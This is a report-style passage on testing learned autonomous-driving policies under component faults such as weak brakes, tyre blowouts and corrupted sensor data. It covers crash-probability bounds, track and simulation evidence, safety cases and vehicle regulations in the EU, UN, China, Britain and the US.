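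Near misses can reveal problems that collision counts do not. Wrong distances did not significantly increase collisions, but significantly reduced the smallest gap between the car and other traffic. Across all error types, this gap averaged 7.0 metres, compared with 8.6 metres without injected errors.

Performance retained is a fair comparison only between policies that drive well on normal routes, because a policy that scores poorly there has few points to lose. In *Fail2Drive*, an older model called TCP scored 24.7 out of 100 on normal routes and 24.5 on altered ones, retaining 99% of its performance. PlanT 2.0 retained only 83% but scored 73.3 on the altered routes. A report should therefore give both scores as well as their ratio.

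Time to detection is most useful alongside the time from the fault to the first violation, a measure *AVFI* proposed. If a fault causes a hazard after 3.6 seconds, the average for OpenPilot's worst bit flips, even an accurate alarm is too late at five seconds.

### Why one average can hide a disaster

Suppose engineers test 20 classes of fault equally often. One policy fails in 5% of runs in every class. Another handles 19 classes perfectly and crashes in every run of the last. Both succeed in 95% of runs, so the overall success rate doesn't show that the second policy always fails on one class. Weighting each class by how often it occurs makes failure on a rare class even harder to notice. If the last class makes up one fault in 1,000, the second policy's weighted success rate is 99.9%.

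Gerstenecker and colleagues found that success rates fell by an average of 22.8% across seven learned models on altered routes. But in one scene, where a large wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, the four best models went from near-perfect scores to zero. One of them, TransFuser++, failed to react even though its lidar could measure the distance to the wall.

These were unfamiliar scenes, not component failures, but the same could happen with faults. Engineers should report a campaign's result for each fault class and scenario, and give the worst result more weight than the average when deciding whether the policy is ready.

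### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a policy crashes with probability $p$ in each run with a given fault, and the runs are independent. The probability of no crash in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy completes $n$ test runs without a crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash probability $p$ is about $3/n$. Showing that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 crash-free runs for each fault class. At 12 minutes per run, that takes 25 days on one hardware test rig, or 500 days for 20 classes.

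The bound shows how little small tests can establish:

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the crash probability |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 240 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Nascimento and colleagues ran about 50 simulations for each of their 200 conditions. At a collision rate of about 1 in 80, roughly half of the conditions would have had no collisions if the injected errors were harmless. The researchers sensibly combined conditions into groups of at least 450 runs before drawing conclusions.

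A good policy can also fail this test by bad luck. If its true crash probability is 1 in 3,000, a third of the target, it has a 37% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a crash. One crash doesn't prove the policy misses the target, but it raises the number of runs needed to about 4,700. Engineers should decide in advance how many crashes they will allow, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding runs until the result looks good.

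The bound also depends on several assumptions:

- **The runs are independent.** Replaying the same scenario in a simulator that always gives the same result adds no information, even if engineers do it 3,000 times.
- **The runs are representative.** The bound applies to the mix of scenarios in the test. If only 1% of the runs with weak brakes take place on a wet downhill road, 3,000 clean runs include about 30 of these, and the bound for that situation is about 10%.
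- **The system stays the same.** If engineers retrain the policy after a crash, the earlier clean runs came from a different policy.
- **The simulator is accurate.** More runs reduce random error but can't correct a wrong model of the car.

Testing more fault classes also raises the chance that a policy passes at least one of them by luck. If its true crash probability were exactly 1 in 1,000 in all 20 classes, it would pass about one class this way. Engineers would need about 6,000 clean runs per class to have 95% confidence in all 20 results at once.

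The tests only have to bound the probability of a crash once a fault has occurred. If a fault occurs on one trip in 100,000 and the policy then crashes in fewer than one in 1,000 of those cases, that fault causes a crash on fewer than one trip in 100 million. Showing this by ordinary driving would take about 300 million trips without such a crash.

### Corrupted steering commands

Faults in the last stages of a driving system are often the most harmful, because few stages remain to correct them. When Yuan and Kurdahi flipped bits in different programs, errors in the control program lowered the success rate more than errors in perception.

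*Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of driving system under corrupted steering commands in CARLA: a conventional system of separate modules, a network that maps camera images directly to commands, and a network that receives processed information, such as the car's deviation from its path. Each had to overtake six slower vehicles at 16 m/s, and all three did so without a collision in 30 undisturbed runs.

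An attacker, itself a trained network, then added a disturbance $\delta_t$ every tenth of a second while the car was beside another vehicle. The steering command became

$$a_t = 0.1\,(\Delta_t + \delta_t) + 0.9\,a_{t-1}, \qquad |\delta_t| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the driving system's own output and $\varepsilon$ limits the disturbance. Even at the maximum, $\varepsilon = 1$, one step changes the steering by only a tenth of its full range. But the changes accumulate. If the driving system did nothing to correct it, a constant disturbance would reach 65% of full steering after one second.

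The modular system handled small disturbances well but was highly vulnerable to large ones. The image-based network was less precise in normal driving and under small disturbances, but more resilient to large ones. The third system stayed stable up to a threshold, then deteriorated sharply. Testing at only one severity could therefore have ranked the designs in the wrong order.

The image-based network was only relatively resilient, as its total reward still fell from 346 to 55 under the largest disturbance. Wu and colleagues gave the modular system a learned correction that switches on when the car's motion doesn't match its commands. This reduced the path error under attack by up to 78%.

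These results are closer to a worst case than to a typical fault. That makes them useful, because a system that survives a well-timed disturbance will probably survive most random ones of the same size. This isn't guaranteed, since a trained adversary can miss the worst disturbance, as one did in the merging experiments.

### Altered sensor data on a real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* tests whether results from recorded data carry over to the road. The researchers tested 72 ways of degrading camera images or lidar scans, first on recordings and on the car's computer. They then took the ones that ran fast enough and applied them to live sensor data in a Volkswagen Passat as it drove at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars. A neural network steered in the camera tests, while the lidar tests used a conventional system.

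Results on recorded data only weakly predicted failures on the road. For the camera network, the rank correlation between steering error on recordings and failure rate in the car was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. None of the five worst cases on recordings were among the five worst on the road. For lidar, the correlation between lost detections and failures was 0.40.

Individual cases differed even more. An image distortion that imitates frosted glass caused a small average steering error on recordings, but the car oversteered and failed at the three highest severities. Simulated raindrops caused more than three times as much error, yet the car completed the route at the highest severity. With one kind of lidar noise, the system kept 96% of its detections on recordings but failed at every severity on the road. It sometimes failed to detect vehicles for a few frames, which may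 have been long enough to mislead the planner.

Each combination of fault and severity had only one outcome on the road, so chance may explain some of these differences. The road tests also covered only one short street at low speed, which can't represent driving in general. But the overall mismatch is strong evidence against approving a policy from recorded data alone. The most detailed snow models took over 20 seconds to process a single lidar scan, so the researchers couldn't use them in a moving car.

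### Kodiak's blowout tests

Kodiak tested tyre failures on its self-driving trucks on a track in 2022. It focused on the front tyres because a truck has only one on each side, while most of the others are in pairs that can share the load.

The company began with low tyre pressure and used the results to adjust its steering control. It then drove with a completely deflated tyre flopping off the rim, to check that the system could still steer. Finally, it mounted a spike on a metal plate and had the truck, towing a trailer, drive its left front tyre over the spike. According to Trucking Dive, the truck was travelling at about 35 mph (56 km/h), and a company spokesperson said the series had eight tests.

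The tyre deflated immediately. Kodiak reports that the truck stayed within 6 inches (15 cm) of the centre of the lane and stopped 3.1 inches (8 cm) from it. This is a good result, because a truck 2.6 metres wide has about half a metre to spare on each side of a 3.6-metre lane. The truck stopped in its lane to avoid dragging bare metal across the track, but Kodiak says that on a highway it would pull onto the shoulder.

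These tests are valuable because they used a real tyre, truck and road. Working up from low pressure to a sudden blowout was a sensible way to limit the danger. However, even eight blowouts without a failure would leave an upper bound of 31% on the failure probability. The speed was also well below that of highway traffic. At 65 mph, the truck would need about 3.4 times the distance to stop with the same braking. The published account doesn't include a blowout in a bend, where the tyre's lost grip matters most.

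Kodiak reported the results itself and did not say that the steering controller was learned. The tests are therefore evidence that automated steering can handle a front blowout on a straight track, but not that a learned policy can. Kodiak also claims that its system handles blowouts better than the average human driver, but describes no comparison tests with human drivers.

### How far to trust simulated tyres

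Track tests are too slow and expensive to provide thousands of runs, so most evidence on tyre faults will have to come from simulation. Its accuracy depends on the manoeuvre. A simple model is good enough for a gentle stop on a straight dry road, because the tyres stay far from the limits of their grip, but it is much less reliable when a damaged tyre starts to slide. DriveFI's model of the car leaves out sliding and skidding because including them would have required further assumptions about the tyres and the road.

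Published stiffness values for flat tyres differ enough to reverse a test result. The earlier example car with a flat rear tyre becomes unstable above 137 km/h with one value and above 101 km/h with another, so at 120 km/h it is stable in one simulation and unstable in the other. If engineers ran 3,000 clean tests with the wrong value, the 3/n bound would give them false confidence.

Testers can compare a simulator with a real vehicle before using it to judge a driving policy. They first fit the simulator's tyre model to measurements at several low pressures. They then use the model to predict the vehicle's sideways movement, rate of turn and stopping distance in a real blowout that they did not use for fitting. If the predictions are close to the measurements, the simulator is probably reliable for similar speeds and bends.

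Where such data are missing, engineers should test the policy across the range of plausible tyre values, as they can in training. If it passes with every value, the result doesn't depend on which one is right. If it passes with only some, more simulation won't show which result is right, so engineers should use a track to test the speeds and bends where the results differ.

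## What must be shown before such a vehicle is approved?

Rules for individual parts set numerical requirements that a car must still meet after certain failures. Rules for a whole automated driving system are much newer, and most require the manufacturer to argue, with evidence, that the system is safe.

### Rules for brakes and tyres

FMVSS 135, the US federal brake standard for cars and other light vehicles, sets limits on a car's stopping distance from 100 km/h (eCFR). The last column of the table gives the deceleration that each limit implies.

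| Condition | Longest permitted stop | Implied deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, cool brakes | 70 m | 6.4 m/s² |
| Anti-lock system failed | 85 m | 5.1 m/s² |
| Hot brakes (at least one of two stops) | 89 m | 4.9 m/s² |
| Front-to-rear brake balancing failed | 110 m | 3.9 m/s² |
| One hydraulic circuit failed | 168 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| Power assistance failed | 168 m | 2.4 m/s² |

For a failed circuit, the general limit in metres at a speed of $V$ km/h is

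$$S \le 0.10\,V + 0.0158\,V^2.$$

The first term equals the distance the car travels in 0.36 seconds, before the brakes take effect. A car that only just meets this limit is still doing 79 km/h after 70 metres, where a fault-free car must have stopped. To stop within that distance, it would have to brake from about 63 km/h instead of 100 km/h.

UN Regulation 13-H, which many other countries apply, has the same limits of 70 and 168 metres. The 1995 rule in which NHTSA created FMVSS 135 dealt partly with harmonising US and European braking rules.

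Both standards test the hardware as a human driver would use it. In the US circuit test, the force on the pedal may not exceed 500 newtons, and the stops begin only after the brake warning light has come on. The standard therefore ensures that some braking remains and that the driver gets a warning. It leaves slowing from 100 to 63 km/h to the driver, and the test does not check whether an automated system would do it.

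A gradual loss of braking force is harder to detect. If a car that only just met the 70-metre limit lost 40% of its braking force through contaminated pads, it would need 110 metres to stop, and the warning light might stay off.

FMVSS 138 requires a tyre pressure monitor to light a warning within 20 minutes once a tyre is 25% below the recommended pressure, and to report its own malfunctions within the same time. A car travelling at 108 km/h covers 36 km in 20 minutes. A warning that late is acceptable for a slow leak but useless for a blowout, and the standard again leaves the response to the driver.

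A learned policy that drives under human supervision falls under different rules. UN Regulation 171, in the version on EUR-Lex, states that driver-assistance systems never replace the driver, so a person remains the fallback when a warning light comes on. A driverless car needs another way to respond to the warning.

### What the safety standards cover

ISO 26262, one of several voluntary standards engineers use to organise this work, deals with malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and whether the driver or others could still avoid that harm. The rating determines how strict the development process must be. For the most demanding safety goals, the standard suggests a rate of dangerous random hardware failures below $10^{-8}$ per hour. It has no equivalent figure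 for a neural network's errors.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that misjudges a scene in glare. This includes most of a learned policy's mistakes. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI and covers training data, model design and testing, and monitoring after release.

The car with the weak brake does not fall clearly on either side of this division. A contaminated pad is not an electrical malfunction, so ISO 26262 may not cover it. The policy's failure to slow down is a limitation of its intended function, but it is dangerous only because of a mechanical fault. Two engineering teams could each reasonably assume that the other was handling the problem.

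Standards for the whole vehicle reduce that risk. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument must cover many topics, including hardware faults, machine learning and maintenance. Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise collision appears earlier, was the standard's principal author. UL 4600 sets no minimum scores for driving performance, so a company can comply only by making a convincing argument.

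### The European Union's rules

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, the driving system of a fully automated vehicle must diagnose its own faults and check whether it can still do the whole driving task. If it can't, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which means stopping in the safest possible place. The target deceleration is at most 4 m/s², but it may be higher after a severe failure.

If a fault affects the brakes or steering, the manoeuvre must account for the remaining performance. This is the closest the regulation comes to requiring a policy to adapt to damage. A car that can brake at only 2.9 m/s² would have to begin its stop earlier, so it would need an estimate of its braking force.

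The clause on collisions is weaker. After an accident, the system must aim to stop the vehicle and then to reach a minimal risk condition. It must not resume normal operation until an operator or self-checks confirm that it is safe. This wording would not clearly have prohibited the Cruise robotaxi's second movement, which its software treated as a manoeuvre to a safer place.

Before approving a vehicle, the authority checks how the system reacts to a fault in any individual unit by feeding in the signals that a failed part would produce. The model report form refers to a "single failure", so combinations of faults get less attention. Testers may load the vehicle to any permitted weight, and the manufacturer must document that the system works at all of them, but the tyres must be at the recommended pressure. Testers can introduce specific faults, but the general test conditions don't require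 a test with a flat tyre.

The regulation does set numerical pass marks for some traffic situations, and they assume healthy brakes. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is above a threshold. For most vehicles, the published thresholds match

$$t = \frac{v}{2\beta} + 0.25\ \text{s},$$

where $v$ is the closing speed and $\beta$ is a deceleration of 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. A car with 60% of that braking would need 2.56 seconds. If the other vehicle cut in at the 1.64-second threshold, the damaged car would hit it at a relative speed of about 38 km/h, however well its policy drove. A pass mark for damaged vehicles therefore needs a different formula.

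Simulation can support an approval but can't replace the required physical tests. The manufacturer has to identify the parameters that most affect the simulator's results, carry their uncertainty through to the output, and add safety margins. For a flat tyre, those parameters would include the tyre's cornering stiffness, which is uncertain.

The regulation contains little about learned software. It requires manufacturers to document data processing if the system keeps learning, and it requires perception to be adequately robust to faulty sensor data but gives no figure for "adequately". Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but the regulation lists no qualification in machine learning.

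After approval, manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay. If a system fails to reach a minimal risk condition when it should, they must report this within a month and again in a yearly summary. The vehicle must also record its failures and every minimal risk manoeuvre. These records could provide the fault rates that crash statistics lack.

In March, a European Commission amendment lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type, but only for automated parking at up to 30 km/h. It also added tests that more closely resemble the failures in this report. Testers cover a sensor, cut a sensor's data connection and disable a relevant vehicle system while the car is moving. The car must react "appropriately", and the approval authority decides what counts as a pass.

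### The new UN and Chinese rules

UN Regulation 185, on automated driving, was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it becomes binding on participating countries unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A companion text, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for countries such as the United States that use a different system.

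According to UN News (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the automated driving system's whole life, and their test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the global text emphasises the safety case instead of setting a single performance figure. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) also describe rules that rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests.

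The texts still have gaps. In October, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching method of assessment (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). SAE, the engineering society, also explained in a submission that manufacturers need not report a car that reached its stopped state in an unsafe place (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). A car that stopped in the fast lane of a motorway could therefore count as a successful fallback.

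Regulators have only begun to discuss learned policies that handle the whole driving task. Japan proposed in October that the UN group first identify the problems with such systems, then consider specific requirements. Japan's concerns include results that are hard to reproduce and crashes whose cause is hard to find. Both matter for component failures, because investigators need to establish whether the fault itself or the policy's response to it caused a crash.

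China has gone straight to a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, if the user of a car with conditional automation fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. This matches the earlier motorway example, where the better option depended on which part had failed.

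### Great Britain and the United States

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act sets up an authorisation system, makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. It leaves most technical requirements, including those on failures and testing, to later regulations. In 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

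In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards, and they don't need government approval before sale. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. None of the standards covers how an automated system drives, with or without a fault. Under an order amended in 2025, companies must report serious crashes involving automated driving within five days, but they don't have to report a fault that the car handles safely.

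This may change slowly. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether the draft global regulation was technically sound and compatible with US standards. Signatories are expected to start incorporating a global regulation once it passes, but they can decline if they explain why. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, behaviour after a crash and fleet maintenance. Comments are open until July 2027.

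California requires permits for testing and deployment. The company certifies that its own tests show the vehicle is safe to operate, and a driverless car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition if its automated system fails. The malfunction reports the state introduced in April go further than the federal order because they can include faults that did not lead to a crash.

### A safety case for weak brakes

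A safety case for the whole vehicle needs a smaller argument for each important fault. Suppose the fault is a 40% loss of braking force. The expected number of deaths per hour from this fault is

$$r = \lambda \; P(\text{crash} \mid \text{fault}) \; P(\text{death} \mid \text{crash}),$$

where $\lambda$ is how often the fault begins per hour of driving. The European regulation suggests $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour as a possible target for all causes together, though manufacturers may use another measure. Every other number in this example is illustrative.

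If the manufacturer allots 1% of the target to this fault, the budget is $10^{-9}$ deaths per hour. If the fault begins once in 100,000 hours and one crash in 100 is fatal, then

$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{fault}) \le \frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-5} \times 10^{-2}} = 1\%.$$

This 1% has to cover the whole time from the start of the fault until someone repairs it. Suppose a car needs full braking in an emergency once every 50 hours of driving, and half of those emergencies end in a crash if the car hasn't detected the fault. The crash risk is about 1% per hour of driving with the undetected fault. If the car drives ten hours a day and tests its brakes each morning, a new fault goes undetected for an average of five driving hours, and the crash probability is about 5%. Testing once an hour reduces it to 0.5%.

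That leaves another 0.5% for driving after detection. By the 3/n bound, showing that the crash rate is within this limit takes about 600 crash-free runs that represent real driving with the fault.

The argument is very sensitive to faults that the test misses. If one weak brake in ten fades only when hot and so passes every gentle test, a car with that brake has about an 86% chance of crashing during the 200 hours it drives before its next service. Averaged over all weak brakes, the probability of a crash rises to about 9%, nine times the allowance. More testing of the policy would not help, because the policy would not slow down for a fault that had not been detected.

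| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The fault begins at most once in 100,000 hours | Maintenance records from the fleet | Brakes wear faster on new routes |
| The car detects it within half an hour on average | Brake tests on real cars with weakened brakes | Some faults appear only in a hard stop |
| The car then slows enough to stop within the road it can see | Closed-loop simulation, with track tests to check the simulator | The estimate of braking force is too high |
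| The car stops driving if too little force remains | Fault injection at several severities | The backup brakes use the same worn pads |

Monitoring can check only some of these numbers. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day total 3.65 million hours a year, so about 37 of these faults should begin each year, enough to notice if the assumed fault rate is badly wrong. But the budget allows this fleet only one death from weak brakes in about 270 years, so a few years without such a death would be almost no evidence that the car meets its budget.

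### What a mathematical proof can cover

Tests examine individual cars and situations, while formal verification tries to prove a property for every case in a defined range. For a braking controller, the range could include all masses from 1,500 to 2,000 kg, all maximum braking forces from 7,200 to 12,000 N and all friction coefficients from 0.5 to 0.8. The weakest braking in this range is

$$a_{\min} = \min\left(\frac{7{,}200}{2{,}000},\ 0.5 \times 9.8\right) = 3.6\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

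Let $d$ be the distance to a stationary obstacle and $v$ the car's speed. The car can still stop if

$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a_{\min}} \ge 0.$$

The proof must show that if $h$ is at least zero now, the controller's next command keeps $h$ at least zero for every mass, force and friction value in the range. If this holds at every step, a car that starts with enough room will always have enough.

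The difficult part is working out what the network will command in all those states. One method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0,\ 0.5v - 0.1d)$, with $v$ between 10 and 12 m/s and $d$ between 20 and 30 metres. Its output must be between 2 and 4. Repeating this for each neuron gives limits on the brake command.

The limits can be too wide to be useful, because simple range arithmetic ignores how values depend on each other. If $y$ is between 2 and 4, range arithmetic puts $y - y$ between −2 and 2, although the answer is always zero. Verifiers split the range into smaller pieces to get tighter limits, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. In 2017, a tool called Reluplex proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons.

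A driving policy with six two-megapixel colour cameras has about 36 million input values at each moment. A range of masses is easy to write down, but nobody has a complete mathematical description of every image that contains a pedestrian, including those taken through a muddy lens. Without one, the statement "the car brakes for every pedestrian" is too imprecise to prove, even with unlimited computing power. Verifiers can prove that small changes to a particular image don't alter the plan, which is a much weaker result.

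The proof for the braking controller also assumes that $d$ and $v$ are correct. It would not apply if a frozen camera reported 40 metres when 10 remained, or if the brakes supplied less than 7,200 N.

A more practical target is the logic that decides when to take control from the learned policy. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, model a switch for delayed data:

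1. The switch selects a time limit and an alternative controller.
2. If an observation arrives within the limit, the learned policy chooses the action.
3. If it doesn't, the alternative controller takes over and acts once an observation arrives.
4. Depending on a condition such as the state of the road, the switch either keeps that controller in charge or lets the cycle start again.

Software then searches the possible settings for the one that performs best while meeting the safety requirements. A short time limit would switch to the cautious controller too often, while a long one would let the policy act on old data. The guarantee applies to the model of the switch, so it depends on how accurate the assumed delays and the assumed behaviour of each controller are. It doesn't show that the learned policy drives well when its data arrive on time.

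### Fixed tests or safety cases

None of the European, UN or US rules described above sets a numerical pass mark for how a learned policy drives a damaged vehicle. China's rules may go further, since its representative told the UN working party that they add more detailed provisions to the global draft. Elsewhere, an authority can require a fault test but must rely largely on its own judgement or the manufacturer's criteria to decide whether the car passed.

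The result of a fixed test does not depend on who wrote the accompanying documents. The 168-metre stopping limit with a failed brake circuit applies to every manufacturer, and a rival or a consumer group can repeat the test. Regulators seem to value this for basic vehicle functions. In January, a UN working party backed a proposal to remove draft wording that would have let manufacturers use a safety case to show that automated vehicles are stable, instead of meeting the existing braking and stability-control rules (listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Screening for ADS vehicles*, 2026).

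Fixed tests cover few situations, and developers can train a policy to pass a published test without improving how it handles similar faults. A safety case can cover faults specific to one design, such as two cameras that share a power supply. It can also cover fault detection, maintenance and repair, which no track test measures. The main weakness of a safety case is that the manufacturer chooses the argument and most of the evidence, and an assessor with less data and less time has to find what is missing.

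Updates make the choice harder, because retraining can change how a policy responds to a fault even if the update had another purpose. The Netherlands has proposed that regulators audit how a company manages its AI, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. That would save much work, but a good process can still produce a policy that drives worse than its predecessor when a camera fails.

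Approval should require both a safety case and a small set of fault tests that the manufacturer repeats after every update. The pass mark should depend on what the damaged car can still do. To test weak brakes, a tester could remove between 20% and 60% of the braking force without telling the manufacturer how much, then check that the car never drives too fast to stop within the clear road ahead. The safety case would cover the faults and combinations of faults that no fixed set of tests can include.
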